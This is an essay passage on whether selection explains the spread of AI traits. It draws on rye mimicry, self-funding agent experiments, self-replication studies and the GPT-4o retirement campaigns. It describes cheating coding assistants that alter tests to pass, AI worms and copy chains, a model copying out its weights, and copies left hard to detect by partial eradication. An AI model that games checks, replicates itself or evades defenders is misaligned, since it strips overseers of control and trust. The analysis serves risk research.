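Rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Farmers pulled up plants that looked out of place and sieved out seeds of the wrong size, so the rye plants that looked most like the crop survived and reproduced. Over many generations, rye evolved larger seeds that stayed on the ear until harvest, and farmers reaped and resowed them along with the wheat. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov described this history in the early twentieth century, and biologists call the result Vavilovian mimicry, or crop mimicry. Where winters were too hard for wheat, rye took over the fields, and people eventually grew it on purpose.

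The farmers' desire for less rye explains the weeding. But nobody wanted rye to look like wheat, and the resemblance only made the farmers' work harder.

Suppose a field contains 1,000 rye plants, of which 50 look like wheat. The farmer pulls up 80 percent of the other, conspicuous plants but only 20 percent of the lookalikes. That leaves 190 conspicuous plants and 40 lookalikes, so the lookalikes rise from 5 to 17 percent of the rye in one season. If every survivor leaves the same number of offspring, and the offspring resemble their parents, the ratio of lookalikes to conspicuous plants quadruples every year. After four years, 93 percent of the rye looks like wheat.

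Suppose a merchant offers more money for clean wheat. The farmer now pulls up 95 percent of the conspicuous plants but misses as many lookalikes as before. The ratio grows sixteenfold each year, and the lookalikes reach 93 percent after two years instead of four. The merchant gets cleaner wheat in the first year, but the stronger incentive also spreads the unwanted trait faster, because it makes the farmer work harder without making him better at recognising lookalikes. If he learned to recognise them as easily as other rye, they would lose their advantage.

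The useless file-sorting program's growth factor diverged from human payoffs because the program copied itself. In the wheat field, the two diverge even though a human inspects every plant. A lookalike weed is worth no more to the farmer than any other weed, but its growth factor is four times as high.

Rye is an imperfect test of premise 2 because a plant can set seed without human approval. A hypothetical AI case avoids this problem. A developer improves a coding assistant in rounds, and in each round staff choose which variants to build on in the next. Some variants cheat by altering the tests so that broken code appears to pass. The first batch has 60 honest variants, 36 clumsy cheats and 4 cheats that the developer's checks cannot detect. Cheating raises a variant's score, so an undetectable cheat leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as an honest variant. The checks catch nine out of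 ten clumsy cheats in each round, so clumsy cheats leave on average only 0.15 times as many descendants as honest variants. After seven rounds, almost no clumsy cheats remain, and there are about 68 undetectable cheats for every 60 honest variants.

People chose every one of these variants without wanting hidden cheats. The cheats build up gradually, as Boudry and Friederich said a Darwinian story requires, and they provoke no countermeasure because those that remain are the ones the checks miss. Boudry and Friederich also objected that arguments from deception tend to assume the selfishness they are supposed to explain. That objection does not apply here, because the coding assistants, like rye, need no intentions.

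Boudry also objects that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This may be true within a single conversation, but it is not true between rounds of development if the developer reuses the weights of whichever variant scored best.

How often real development works like this is an empirical question, and the numbers above are only assumptions. Developers also have advantages that farmers lacked, since they can change their checks between rounds, study a model's internal workings, and go back to an old version if a new one turns out badly. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, and that models now do better on alignment tests. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because test scores would also rise if models became better at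 hiding their faults.

### Incomplete, with humans still in charge

Breeders' tastes explain why spaniels have floppy ears, even though they don't explain how the ears grow. An incentive explanation is better judged by whether the decision-makers' incentives predict which trait will spread. They do for spaniels and cigarettes, but they predict the wrong trait for the coding assistants, since the developer and its customers would all be better off with honest variants.

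A defender of incentive accounts can reply that economists already study buyers who cannot judge quality. In George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, bad cars drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. An incentive account can similarly explain why a developer's checks are poor, since better checks cost money and other people may bear most of the harm when checks fail. If the law made developers pay for hidden faults, they would presumably spend more on finding them.

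The developer's incentives explain how good the checks are, and for policy that may be the most important part. But selection is needed to explain what gets past the checks. In Akerlof's used-car market, the seller knows that the car is bad and gains by keeping quiet, whereas nobody on the developer's staff knows about the hidden cheats or gains by concealing them. Variants with hidden cheats become common through selection, because they differ from other variants, pass the difference on, and get through the checks more often.

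The incentive restatement, which was supposed to work without selection, therefore fails in this case even though premise 2 is true. Incentives can still be part of the explanation, and often the larger part. But the proposed limit is in the wrong place if it assumes that incentives explain everything until humans stop deciding. They already explain less when the people deciding cannot recognise a trait or trace its harms back to it. A fine on the developer will help if it leads to better checks. If it only makes the developer apply the old checks more strictly, it may have the same effect as the merchant's higher price for clean wheat.

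This supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hendrycks draws. Hidden cheats spread because they raise a score that the developer rewards, but this does not imply that they will also seek power or resist being switched off. Once the developer learns that something is wrong, it can still stop running the whole lineage, including the honest variants, without first working out which ones cheat.

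## AI that pays its own running costs

A company that no longer wants an AI agent can stop paying for the computer it runs on. Nobody can do this with a self-funding AI, which pays its running costs from money it earns and controls. How much else people would lose depends on what "controls" means. One person may legally own the money while someone else, or a program, holds the key needed to spend it, and a third party may receive what is left after the bills are paid.

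### Owning, spending and keeping money

No AI system can currently own money in its own right. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that the law does not recognise AI software as an independent actor and usually holds its developers or operators liable instead. But an agent can control money through a cryptocurrency wallet, because anyone or anything with the wallet's secret key can spend its contents. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a family whose dead father left a trading agent running. The family has a will and a court order, but they can't spend the money they own because they don't have the key, and they have no address at which to serve the papers. They would have a better chance if the wallet held stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that an issuing company keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar,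 because the issuer can freeze them.

An agent can also control its spending without keeping the surplus. In an earlier scene of the same fiction, an agent pays its own bills and sends its owner the profit every Friday. Qu and colleagues describe three possible arrangements for agents that copy themselves. Each copy could keep everything it earns, share one wallet with the developer and the other copies, or pay the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. They expect the arrangements that benefit developers to appear first, since developers have a reason to build those. This is an ordinary incentive explanation, and it covers every self-funding agent that still makes money for somebody.

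Qu and colleagues also state when an agent pays its way. Its expected revenue *R* over some period must at least equal its costs over that period:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(fees) + *C*(retries)

The last term is the money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that only just meets this condition has no money left for copies, so its growth factor is at most 1. An agent can also run out of money even if its average income covers its costs. Suppose an agent starts with $100, costs $100 a month to run, and earns either $240 or nothing each month with equal probability. It earns $120 a month on average, but half of all such agents run out of money in the first month.

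### Conway's automaton

In February 2026 the engineer Sigil Wen announced what he claimed was the first AI to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself without human help. He called the AI an automaton and the project Conway. Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy* notes that the automaton's parts already existed. Wen combined them under the rule that the agent must stop if it doesn't earn enough to keep running.

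Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's published code and description, describes a program that pays its own running costs. When first started, the program creates a wallet and asks the user for a name and a "genesis prompt", its initial instructions. It then rents a server and pays for a language model, both in stablecoins. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton rents a second server, funds a new wallet, writes a genesis prompt for its "child" and starts it. Conway Research expects "selection pressure" to decide which lineages survive. Every child inherits three fixed rules, the first of which forbids harming people even if the automaton must shut down as a result.

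The code shows what the automaton can do in principle, but there is much less evidence that it earns enough to cover its running costs. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investor newsletter, quotes the project's website on the first automaton: "It is running. It is earning." That is the founder's claim, and Conway Research's description gives no revenue figures or count of descendants. In August 2026, Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* still described earning and copying as things the automaton can do, again without figures. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat, reports more than 230 hours of running on Conway's servers, which is only about ten days. A wallet filled by a person could last that long, and Conway's software includes a command that lets the creator add money.

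Human companies also supply everything the automaton buys, and they can refuse to sell to it even though it controls its own spending. Wen wrote that he had bought more servers to provide "more homes for automatons", and the language models come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, raised this dependence as an objection to Wen's talk of sovereignty, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*.

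### What AI-run businesses have earned

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have published much more about their own trial. In 2025 they put a version of Anthropic's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them metal cubes at a loss.

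Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius did better, with newer models, better tools and a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price. It mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, and it opened branches in New York and London. The sums were still small. A second AI system, acting as chief executive, set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and reported a total of $2,649.20 in one of its messages.

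Claudius set prices but could not make payments, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. People also stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and stepped in when Claudius made mistakes, such as agreeing to an onion contract that US law forbids. Anthropic does not say whether the profits would have covered the cost of running the models or the wages of these helpers. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco boutique under an AI manager called Luna, which had a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Both shops depend on a company that funded them and can close them, so neither is self-funding as premise 3 requires.

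Agents that have to pay for their own computing power seem to struggle. *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, in Dagens PS, reports that the platform iLands had over 89,000 of them in early October 2026, by the company's count. In September, 173 agents stood idle because their money had run out. Those still running were not necessarily covering their costs. One called Wren had offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. At the end of September it had earned nothing and was running on what somebody had given it, with enough left for five more days. Another, Yun, had tried for two weeks to earn its first $20.

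The success stories are hard to check. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays an account of a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money. The sixth looked for paid programming tasks, wrote books to sell, and was still running after five months. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports a developer's claim that a model, told that its owner had died, opened a wallet and won about $5 in online contests within 30 hours. That rate would come to about $120 a month, but the model used some forty helper agents, and the account does not compare their cost with the prize money. There is almost no data on agents for which failure has real consequences, according to a funding request on Manifund for an experiment that would give agents $10 each and let them run until the money was gone.

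Spore.fun, an experiment that started in December 2024, has a public record of descendants. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mainly on attention, and used the proceeds to pay for computing. An agent whose coins reached a total value of $500,000 could have children, and one that didn't reach this value in time had to destroy itself. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) counted two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. The average number of children per agent rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67 and 0.25. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

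People had a large part in the outcome, although the project's motto was that only AI should create AI. Human traders supplied the money, hoping to sell their coins at a profit. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that holders of a parent agent's coin voted on the traits of its children. When fast traders and bots bought up new coins at launch and ruined the first offspring, the developers rewrote the launch procedure. They also kept a switch to shut down any agent. The incentives of traders and developers could explain most of this.

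### The same profit, spent in two ways

None of these cases documents an agent covering all its costs for long by selling its work. But costs are falling and models are improving, so it is worth asking what would happen if one did.

Suppose two agents do the same work equally well. Each earns $120 a month and costs $100 to run. The first pays its $20 surplus to an owner, so after two years there is still one such agent and the owner has $480. The second has no owner and spends its surplus on copies of itself, which cost $100 each. The formula from the insurers' case, 1 + *sπ/K*, gives a monthly growth factor of 1 + 20/100, or 1.2. After 24 months there are about 80 copies for every one at the start, though an agent starting alone would reach only 52 because it needs five months to save for its first copy. If a developer took half of each surplus, the growth factor would be 1.1, and there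 would be about ten copies for every one at the start.

Both agents do the same work at the same price, so customers have no reason to favour the second. Anyone who wanted to own an agent would prefer the first. The second kind becomes eighty times as common only because of what happens to the $20.

The companies that sell computing power and access to models do gain from the growth, since eighty copies pay them up to $8,000 a month. A self-funding AI needs a willing seller every month, unlike a program that copies itself onto computers without permission. The seller may accept customers automatically and never learn that one of them has no owner. But it can change that policy, and a law that made sellers liable for ownerless customers would give it a reason to. Premise 3 is therefore only half true in this case, because a human company sets the terms on which each copy can run, even though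 nobody decides that another copy should exist.

### What customers can limit

Customers also decide who earns the $120. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes small, self-copying programs on the Ethereum network that sell digital pictures of themselves and use the proceeds to pay for their offspring. Programs whose pictures sell for more can leave more offspring, so buyers' tastes shape the population, as in Darwin's unconscious selection.

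Customers' budgets are limited too. Suppose customers spend $12,000 a month on a certain kind of work, and 100 agents share it equally, earning $120 each. Fifty pay their surplus to owners and fifty spend it on copies. After a month there are 60 copying agents, and all 110 agents earn about $109 each. At 120 agents, each earns $100, which only covers its running costs, so growth stops. Competition has limited the increase to one fifth instead of eightyfold, and customers get more work for the same money.

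This reply is strong, but it concerns the number of agents, not the kind. Suppose owners won't keep an agent whose surplus is below $5 a month. By the second month there are about 115 agents with a surplus of $4 each, so some owners switch theirs off. From then on the surplus stays near $5, and the number of copying agents grows by about 5 percent a month. They replace the owned agents, and after a little over a year no owned agents are left. Customers never chose this, because they buy the work and do not see where the surplus goes.

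Human owners would probably compete harder than this. A copy that costs $100 and yields $20 a month pays for itself in five months, and investors would rush to finance more of them. The number of owned agents could then grow by more than 20 percent a month, while ownerless agents would have to save up for each copy unless somebody lent them money. As long as profits are high, human greed is enough to explain the growth. Ownerless agents have an advantage only where profits are too low to be worth a person's trouble, so they would probably be found in work that barely covers its costs. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent does not need to be profitable all the time or at everything, and that one narrow kind of task may be enough.

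Demand is a poor safeguard when the income does not come from satisfied customers. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that adjusts its methods to earn more may drift into spam or phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money). The victims' money pays for the next copy as well as a customer's would. Victims would refuse if they understood what was happening, but the agent earns its money from those who do not. The police and the banks still have a reason to stop the fraud, but they can act only after somebody discovers it.

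### When AI systems are the customers

Agents can also sell to one another. Conway's design allows an agent to build a service, charge other agents for it and spend the revenue on more computing power. It may seem that human demand would then stop mattering, but payments between agents only move money around within the group. Suppose human customers spend *H* a month on the agents' work, and each agent pays *F* a month to humans for servers, models and electricity. Since the agents together cannot keep paying out more than they take in, their number cannot stay above

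*H/F*

With *H* at $12,000 and *F* at $100, the limit is 120 agents, as before. If each agent buys $30 of what it needs from other agents, *F* falls to $70 and the limit rises to 171. If *F* fell to $10, the limit would be 1,200. AI customers therefore raise the limit only to the extent that AI suppliers replace human ones. Conway's automatons are far from replacing human suppliers, since they rent servers from Wen's company and use models that other companies own.

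If AI systems also controlled the data centres and power stations and kept the income from them, *F* would approach zero. Human demand would then not limit their spread, though the supply of chips, electricity and land still would. The economist Anton Korinek has studied an economy of this kind. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) starts from an observer from another galaxy who watches humans and machines interact on Earth. Korinek treats humans and machines symmetrically, as agents that contribute to the economy and use up scarce resources, whereas economic models usually treat machines as tools that people own. He had already listed this approach as a key contribution in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018).

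The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population grows until incomes fall to what people need to survive. For an AI agent, that level is its running cost. In the example above, competition drives earnings down to $100 a month, which is enough for the agents but not for a person who does the same work. According to Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek fears that superintelligent machines, or artificially enhanced humans, may command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. This is a possible outcome in a model, and the trials of AI shopkeepers provide no evidence that it has begun. People who own land or power stations could also do well for a time by selling to the machines.

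*AI Agent Economics* (2026) provides some early evidence on how AI agents trade. In its experiments, agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without economic instructions, they produced goods, exchanged resources and gave one another temporary support. But the researchers designed the scarcity, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about trade, so the result may be weak evidence about markets that nobody set up. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, lists many open questions about economies in which AI agents carry out long tasks with little human oversight.

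Korinek's symmetry also matters for the incentive account. If AI customers compare offers and pick the best one, their purchases can still explain which agents earn money. But humans would no longer be making the choices, so a government could not change them by fining or persuading human buyers. It would have to work through whatever the agents still needed from people, such as electricity or a place to put the servers.

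## AI that copies itself

A program that copies itself onto other people's machines is the clearest case for premise 3 because, unlike a self-funding AI, it needs no willing seller. But a program that can copy itself once may still be unable to multiply, which requires each copy to make further copies. Even if the copies multiply, they evolve only if they also meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, differential success and heredity.

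### Copies and chains in tests

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could make a single copy of themselves. The researchers connected 32 language models to software that let them operate a computer, told each one to copy itself, and gave it ten trials. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately, worked like the original and did not depend on it. Eleven of the 32 systems managed this. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. The researchers had given the systems access to the machine that would receive the copy.

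Pan and colleagues mostly used models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that relies on OpenAI's servers can copy its own software, but OpenAI could still stop the original and the copy together.

RepliBench, a 2025 test suite by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, splits self-replication into parts, with 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies and keeping them running. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many parts but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. Success at the parts can overstate an agent's ability to complete the whole process. If the stages are independent, an agent that gets through each of four stages 80 percent of the time will get through all four only about 41 percent of the time.

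*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's later figures, which rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The paper's own study, done for the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence, including breaking into the machine that would receive the copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, or 6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81 percent, not counting four runs in which it refused the task.

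However, the Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copying themselves. Among models that copied their own weights, a smaller version of Qwen had the highest success rate, at 33 percent (16 of 48 attempts). The targets were also easy. Each had a single weakness and no further defences, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real internet would probably be finding machines that are vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

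A chain of copies was harder to produce than a single copy. One Qwen model produced a working copy in 19 percent of its attempts on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, again excluding refusals. If every copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach the third copy. But in a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and left working copies in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed the original instructions to the next, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. A person decided to start the copying, but nobody decided on any of the three individual copies, as premise 3 requires.

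In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a Toronto-led team (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) tested how a program that runs a language model on the machines it has taken over spreads through a larger network. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), they released it 15 times, for a week each time, into an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run.

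Anthropic published the most recent results on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the many steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic predicted that small models would reach this level by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that the company also ran a model with 25 billion parameters on 15 linked television boxes costing about $55 each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's estimate of how fast such a system would spread rests on one type of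 gadget and one past outbreak, and that nobody has independently verified the work.

Nobody has yet documented a self-sustaining lineage of AI systems outside a test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were apparently looking for the answers to a test. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, but other researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers told it, through training documents, that it would soon have to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 percent. But a lineage can spread without spontaneous attempts if each copy passes an instruction to the next, as the four-country chain showed.

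### Worms that multiply without evolving

Computer worms met premise 3 long before language models existed. Robert Tappan Morris released a famous one in 1988, and the damage showed that the internet needed security rules, according to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*. The theoretical biologist Alex Washburne concludes that replication is nothing new in AI. The range of things a copy can do when it arrives is new. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* explains that an ordinary worm exploits a fixed set of flaws, so updates that repair them stop it. An AI worm, however, can look for a different weakness in each machine.

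Ordinary computer worms are a problem for premise 4, which says that selection explains what spreads where nobody decides. If every infected machine infects one more each day, a single copy becomes 1,024 in ten days. Nobody decided on those copies, but selection doesn't explain them either, because they are all identical. The worm spread because its author wrote a working program and many machines had the flaw it exploited.

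If two different worms compete for the same machines, selection can make the better one more common even though neither changes. But selection stops once no differences remain among the worms, so Premise 4 holds only where copies vary.

### What an AI copy inherits

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that an AI system that copies its own weight file cannot evolve, because the copy is perfect. He therefore tested a less reliable method, in which a small language model writes out a short program from memory and that program trains a new model to write the same program. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest contained fatal mistakes, since almost any change to working code breaks it. When Hintze added comments to the program, a mistake in a comment did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the mutant inherited it.

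This shows that language models can pass on variation, but Hintze's models were tiny, with at most about 1.2 million parameters. A full-sized model that taught its offspring in a similar way would need billions of words of training text and days of computing time, which he considers infeasible for now. He also found that selection lowers the rate of copying errors. Unlike an organism, a language model can bring that rate to zero, and its lineage would then stop evolving.

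But an AI agent can pass on more than its weights. One copy of the Toronto worm rewrote a list of forbidden network addresses in its own code, though nobody had told it to. Another removed a faulty check that was making copies crash on certain machines. If later copies inherit a change like that, they can run on more machines than copies without it, which is the difference that matters for their spread.

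Copies can also inherit written notes. In Anthropic's study, copies of a small Qwen model read notes that earlier copies had left, and their success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The improvement alone does not show selection. If every copy learns equally well from its predecessors, none spreads at the expense of another. Selection would begin once some copies left better notes and had more descendants as a result.

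Some agents could copy themselves without copying any model weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes agents such as OpenClaw that consist of a few text files and use a language model supplied by someone else. These files are easy to copy and alter, so a lineage of such agents could vary a good deal, but it would depend on whoever supplies the model. A comment under another forum post, *adaptive agentic worms are here*, predicts that Lewontin's three conditions will be met together once models can keep learning while they work. Inherited notes and edited code might allow this sooner, though nobody has shown selection acting on either.

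### What selection produces when nobody sets the goal

Artificial-life researchers have studied blind selection among programs for decades. Müller and his co-authors use Tierra, an early experiment, as their model of an ecosystem. Its self-copying programs descended from hand-written ancestors. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) notes that symbiotic strategies as well as parasites appeared there without outside guidance.

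In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, none of which copied itself. They ran programs in pairs, so that one could overwrite the other, and occasionally changed a byte at random. The system had no command for reproduction, but programs that copied themselves appeared and took over.

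The researchers also set the programs a mathematical problem and rewarded a correct answer by raising the program's chance of interacting from 30 percent to as much as 100 percent. The number of solved problems nevertheless fell at first. The earliest copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for mathematics, and they overwrote programs that could solve the problem but could not copy themselves. They were later replaced by a copier that needed only a few bytes. This left room for code that solved the problem, and the number of solutions rose again.

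The compact copier also won in runs without the reward, because random changes were less likely to break it, but it took longer. When the researchers removed the instruction that the compact copier relied on, a third type reliably replaced the early copiers only if there was a reward. People who do not control reproduction can therefore still influence which programs spread if they control something that helps programs reproduce.

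Blind selection does not always favour destructive programs either. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes a similar soup in which running, interacting and copying all draw on one limited supply of energy. The self-copying programs evolved strategies that did not destroy their neighbours, even when they had to earn energy by solving tasks together. This is evidence against assuming that selfish programs win whenever nobody is doing the selecting. It is less reassuring about how people would fare, because the programs cooperated with one another and the soup contained no people for them to exploit.

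### Selection without copies

Selection may not need copying, because the definition given at the start also covers differences in how well variants persist. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents and starts no new ones. It reviews 900 of them regularly and shuts down 10 percent of these each month. The other 100 run on an account that most people have forgotten, and only 1 percent of these disappear each month. After two years, about 72 of the reviewed agents and 79 of the forgotten ones are left. Without any copying, the forgotten agents have gone from a tenth of the total to more than half.

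Several recent works treat persistence of this kind as a form of selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection can build up adaptations without meeting Lewontin's conditions, and that patterns can last without reproducing. In a simulation in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), patterns formed at random, and the longer-lasting ones came to dominate even though none was copied from a template. The same work grants that this does not demonstrate open-ended evolution.

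Persistence without copying is a weak process. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) modelled ecosystems and found that the average surviving system seemed to improve over time for the "trivial reason" that many poor ones had died out. Similarly, the forgotten agents became a larger share of the total, but no agent became better at avoiding notice. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) reports the view of several philosophers and biologists that Darwinian selection is the stronger force wherever things reproduce and pass on their traits.

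*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger process. In its model, the environment produces two kinds of unit, and each unit alters the environment in a way that makes more of its own kind likely. At regular intervals the model destroys every unit and leaves only the alterations. Even so, the kind that alters its surroundings more becomes more common. Papale and colleagues call the stability of these alterations "memory", and it plays the role that heredity plays among organisms. The model adds no new variants, so it explains how the mix changes but not where new traits come from.

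AI agents could meet these conditions without copying themselves. Suppose a company shuts down all its agents every night and starts new ones every morning. Some agents write long notes in a shared folder, and agents that read them tend to work the same way and write more notes. The habit can spread through the company even though a person starts every agent. If the notes make the agents more useful, the company's incentives explain why it keeps the notes. If the notes only waste time and no person checks the folder, the habit spreads because new agents read what earlier ones wrote. Premise 3 doesn't cover this case, since these agents haven't funded themselves, copied themselves or persuaded anybody.

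### Does incomplete eradication breed resistance?

Müller and his co-authors warn that trying to remove evolving AI could make it harder to remove. In a passage Boudry quotes, they compare this to antibiotics, which promote resistant bacteria. Defenders who delete most copies of an AI worm would leave the ones that were hardest to find, just as weeding spared the rye that looked like wheat.

The argument works only if the copies differ in some heritable way. Suppose defenders clean 99 percent of the machines infected by a worm that never changes. The remaining copies may sit on computers that nobody maintains, but they are no better at hiding than the ones defenders removed. If they spread back to well-kept machines, the same scanner will find them. Copies that inherited notes about which scanners to avoid could get better at hiding over time.

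Boudry accepts the mechanism and even thinks it plausible that some AI systems will go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, and that people would find them very hard to eradicate. But he denies that this would be the end of the world. Malware and its opponents have been adapting to each other for decades, and although some viruses alter their own code to escape detection, defenders have caught up long before every computer was infected. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. Well-behaved AI systems would help hunt the feral ones, so in his view only a rogue system that improved itself extremely fast could win for good.

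The history of malware partly supports him, since it shows that imperfect defence can keep a threat tolerable for a long time. But people write the new versions of most malware, so the record mainly shows how defenders fare against human programmers, who want money or information and can sometimes be arrested. It is less certain how defenders would fare against a lineage that produced its own variants.

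Speed could favour either self-copying AI or its defenders. Air and colleagues report that each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But copying a large model moves a lot of data, over 100 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model in those tests, and defenders can watch for that. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that AI worms face a trade-off between stealth and speed that helps defenders. Selection might favour slow, quiet copies, which would be hard to eradicate but would take longer to do widespread harm.

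### Release, neglect and defence

Human incentives still explain much of this risk. Unless an AI system escapes by itself, somebody has to release the first copy, and that person usually expects to gain. Air and colleagues mention criminals and groups aligned with governments, who could use self-copying AI to steal information or evade sanctions. A worm that runs on hijacked computers is especially attractive because, as TechTarget notes, each further infection costs the attacker nothing. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer quoted by ETV Bharat, thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger threat than AI systems that go rogue.

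Incentives also explain why there are so many vulnerable machines. Anthropic based its estimate on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap television boxes, that included more than two million at its peak. A company that sells a box for $55 earns little by providing security updates for years. The buyer may never notice that someone else is using the box, and most of the damage falls on strangers. A law that made manufacturers pay for part of that damage would give them a reason to secure the boxes, which would leave fewer machines for any worm, evolving or not, to infect.

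The same reasoning applies to defence. Companies spend more on detection when an intrusion would cost them more. AI developers decide how much weight their safety rules give to replication, and lately they have given it less. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved self-replication into a research category, so it no longer delays a release, and that Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

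Incentives explain less once a self-copying program has been released. A prison sentence may deter the next author, but it does not slow copies that are already running. If those copies are identical, their spread depends on how the program works and how many machines are vulnerable to it, and selection plays no part. If they vary, one line of copies may inherit a note about which devices never receive updates, and outgrow the rest. By then the author may be in prison, the owners of the devices don't know about the copies, and the defenders want to remove every variant. As with the useless file-sorting program, human incentives affect how many copies survive, but the line with the note becomes more common through selection.

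## AI that wins human patrons

Unlike a program that copies itself without anyone's consent, a patron-seeking AI depends on people who keep choosing to maintain, fund or copy it. Premise 3 covers such a system only if it has influenced those choices in some way beyond being likeable. The best-known candidate is GPT-4o, whose users campaigned twice to stop OpenAI from retiring it.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

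GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from its release in May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models during a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked.

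On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, though that would be 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to recreate it. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Software developers could still use some versions, but according to Wu, the newest one that OpenAI has left unchanged is from November 2024, so it lacks the later changes that ChatGPT's users knew.

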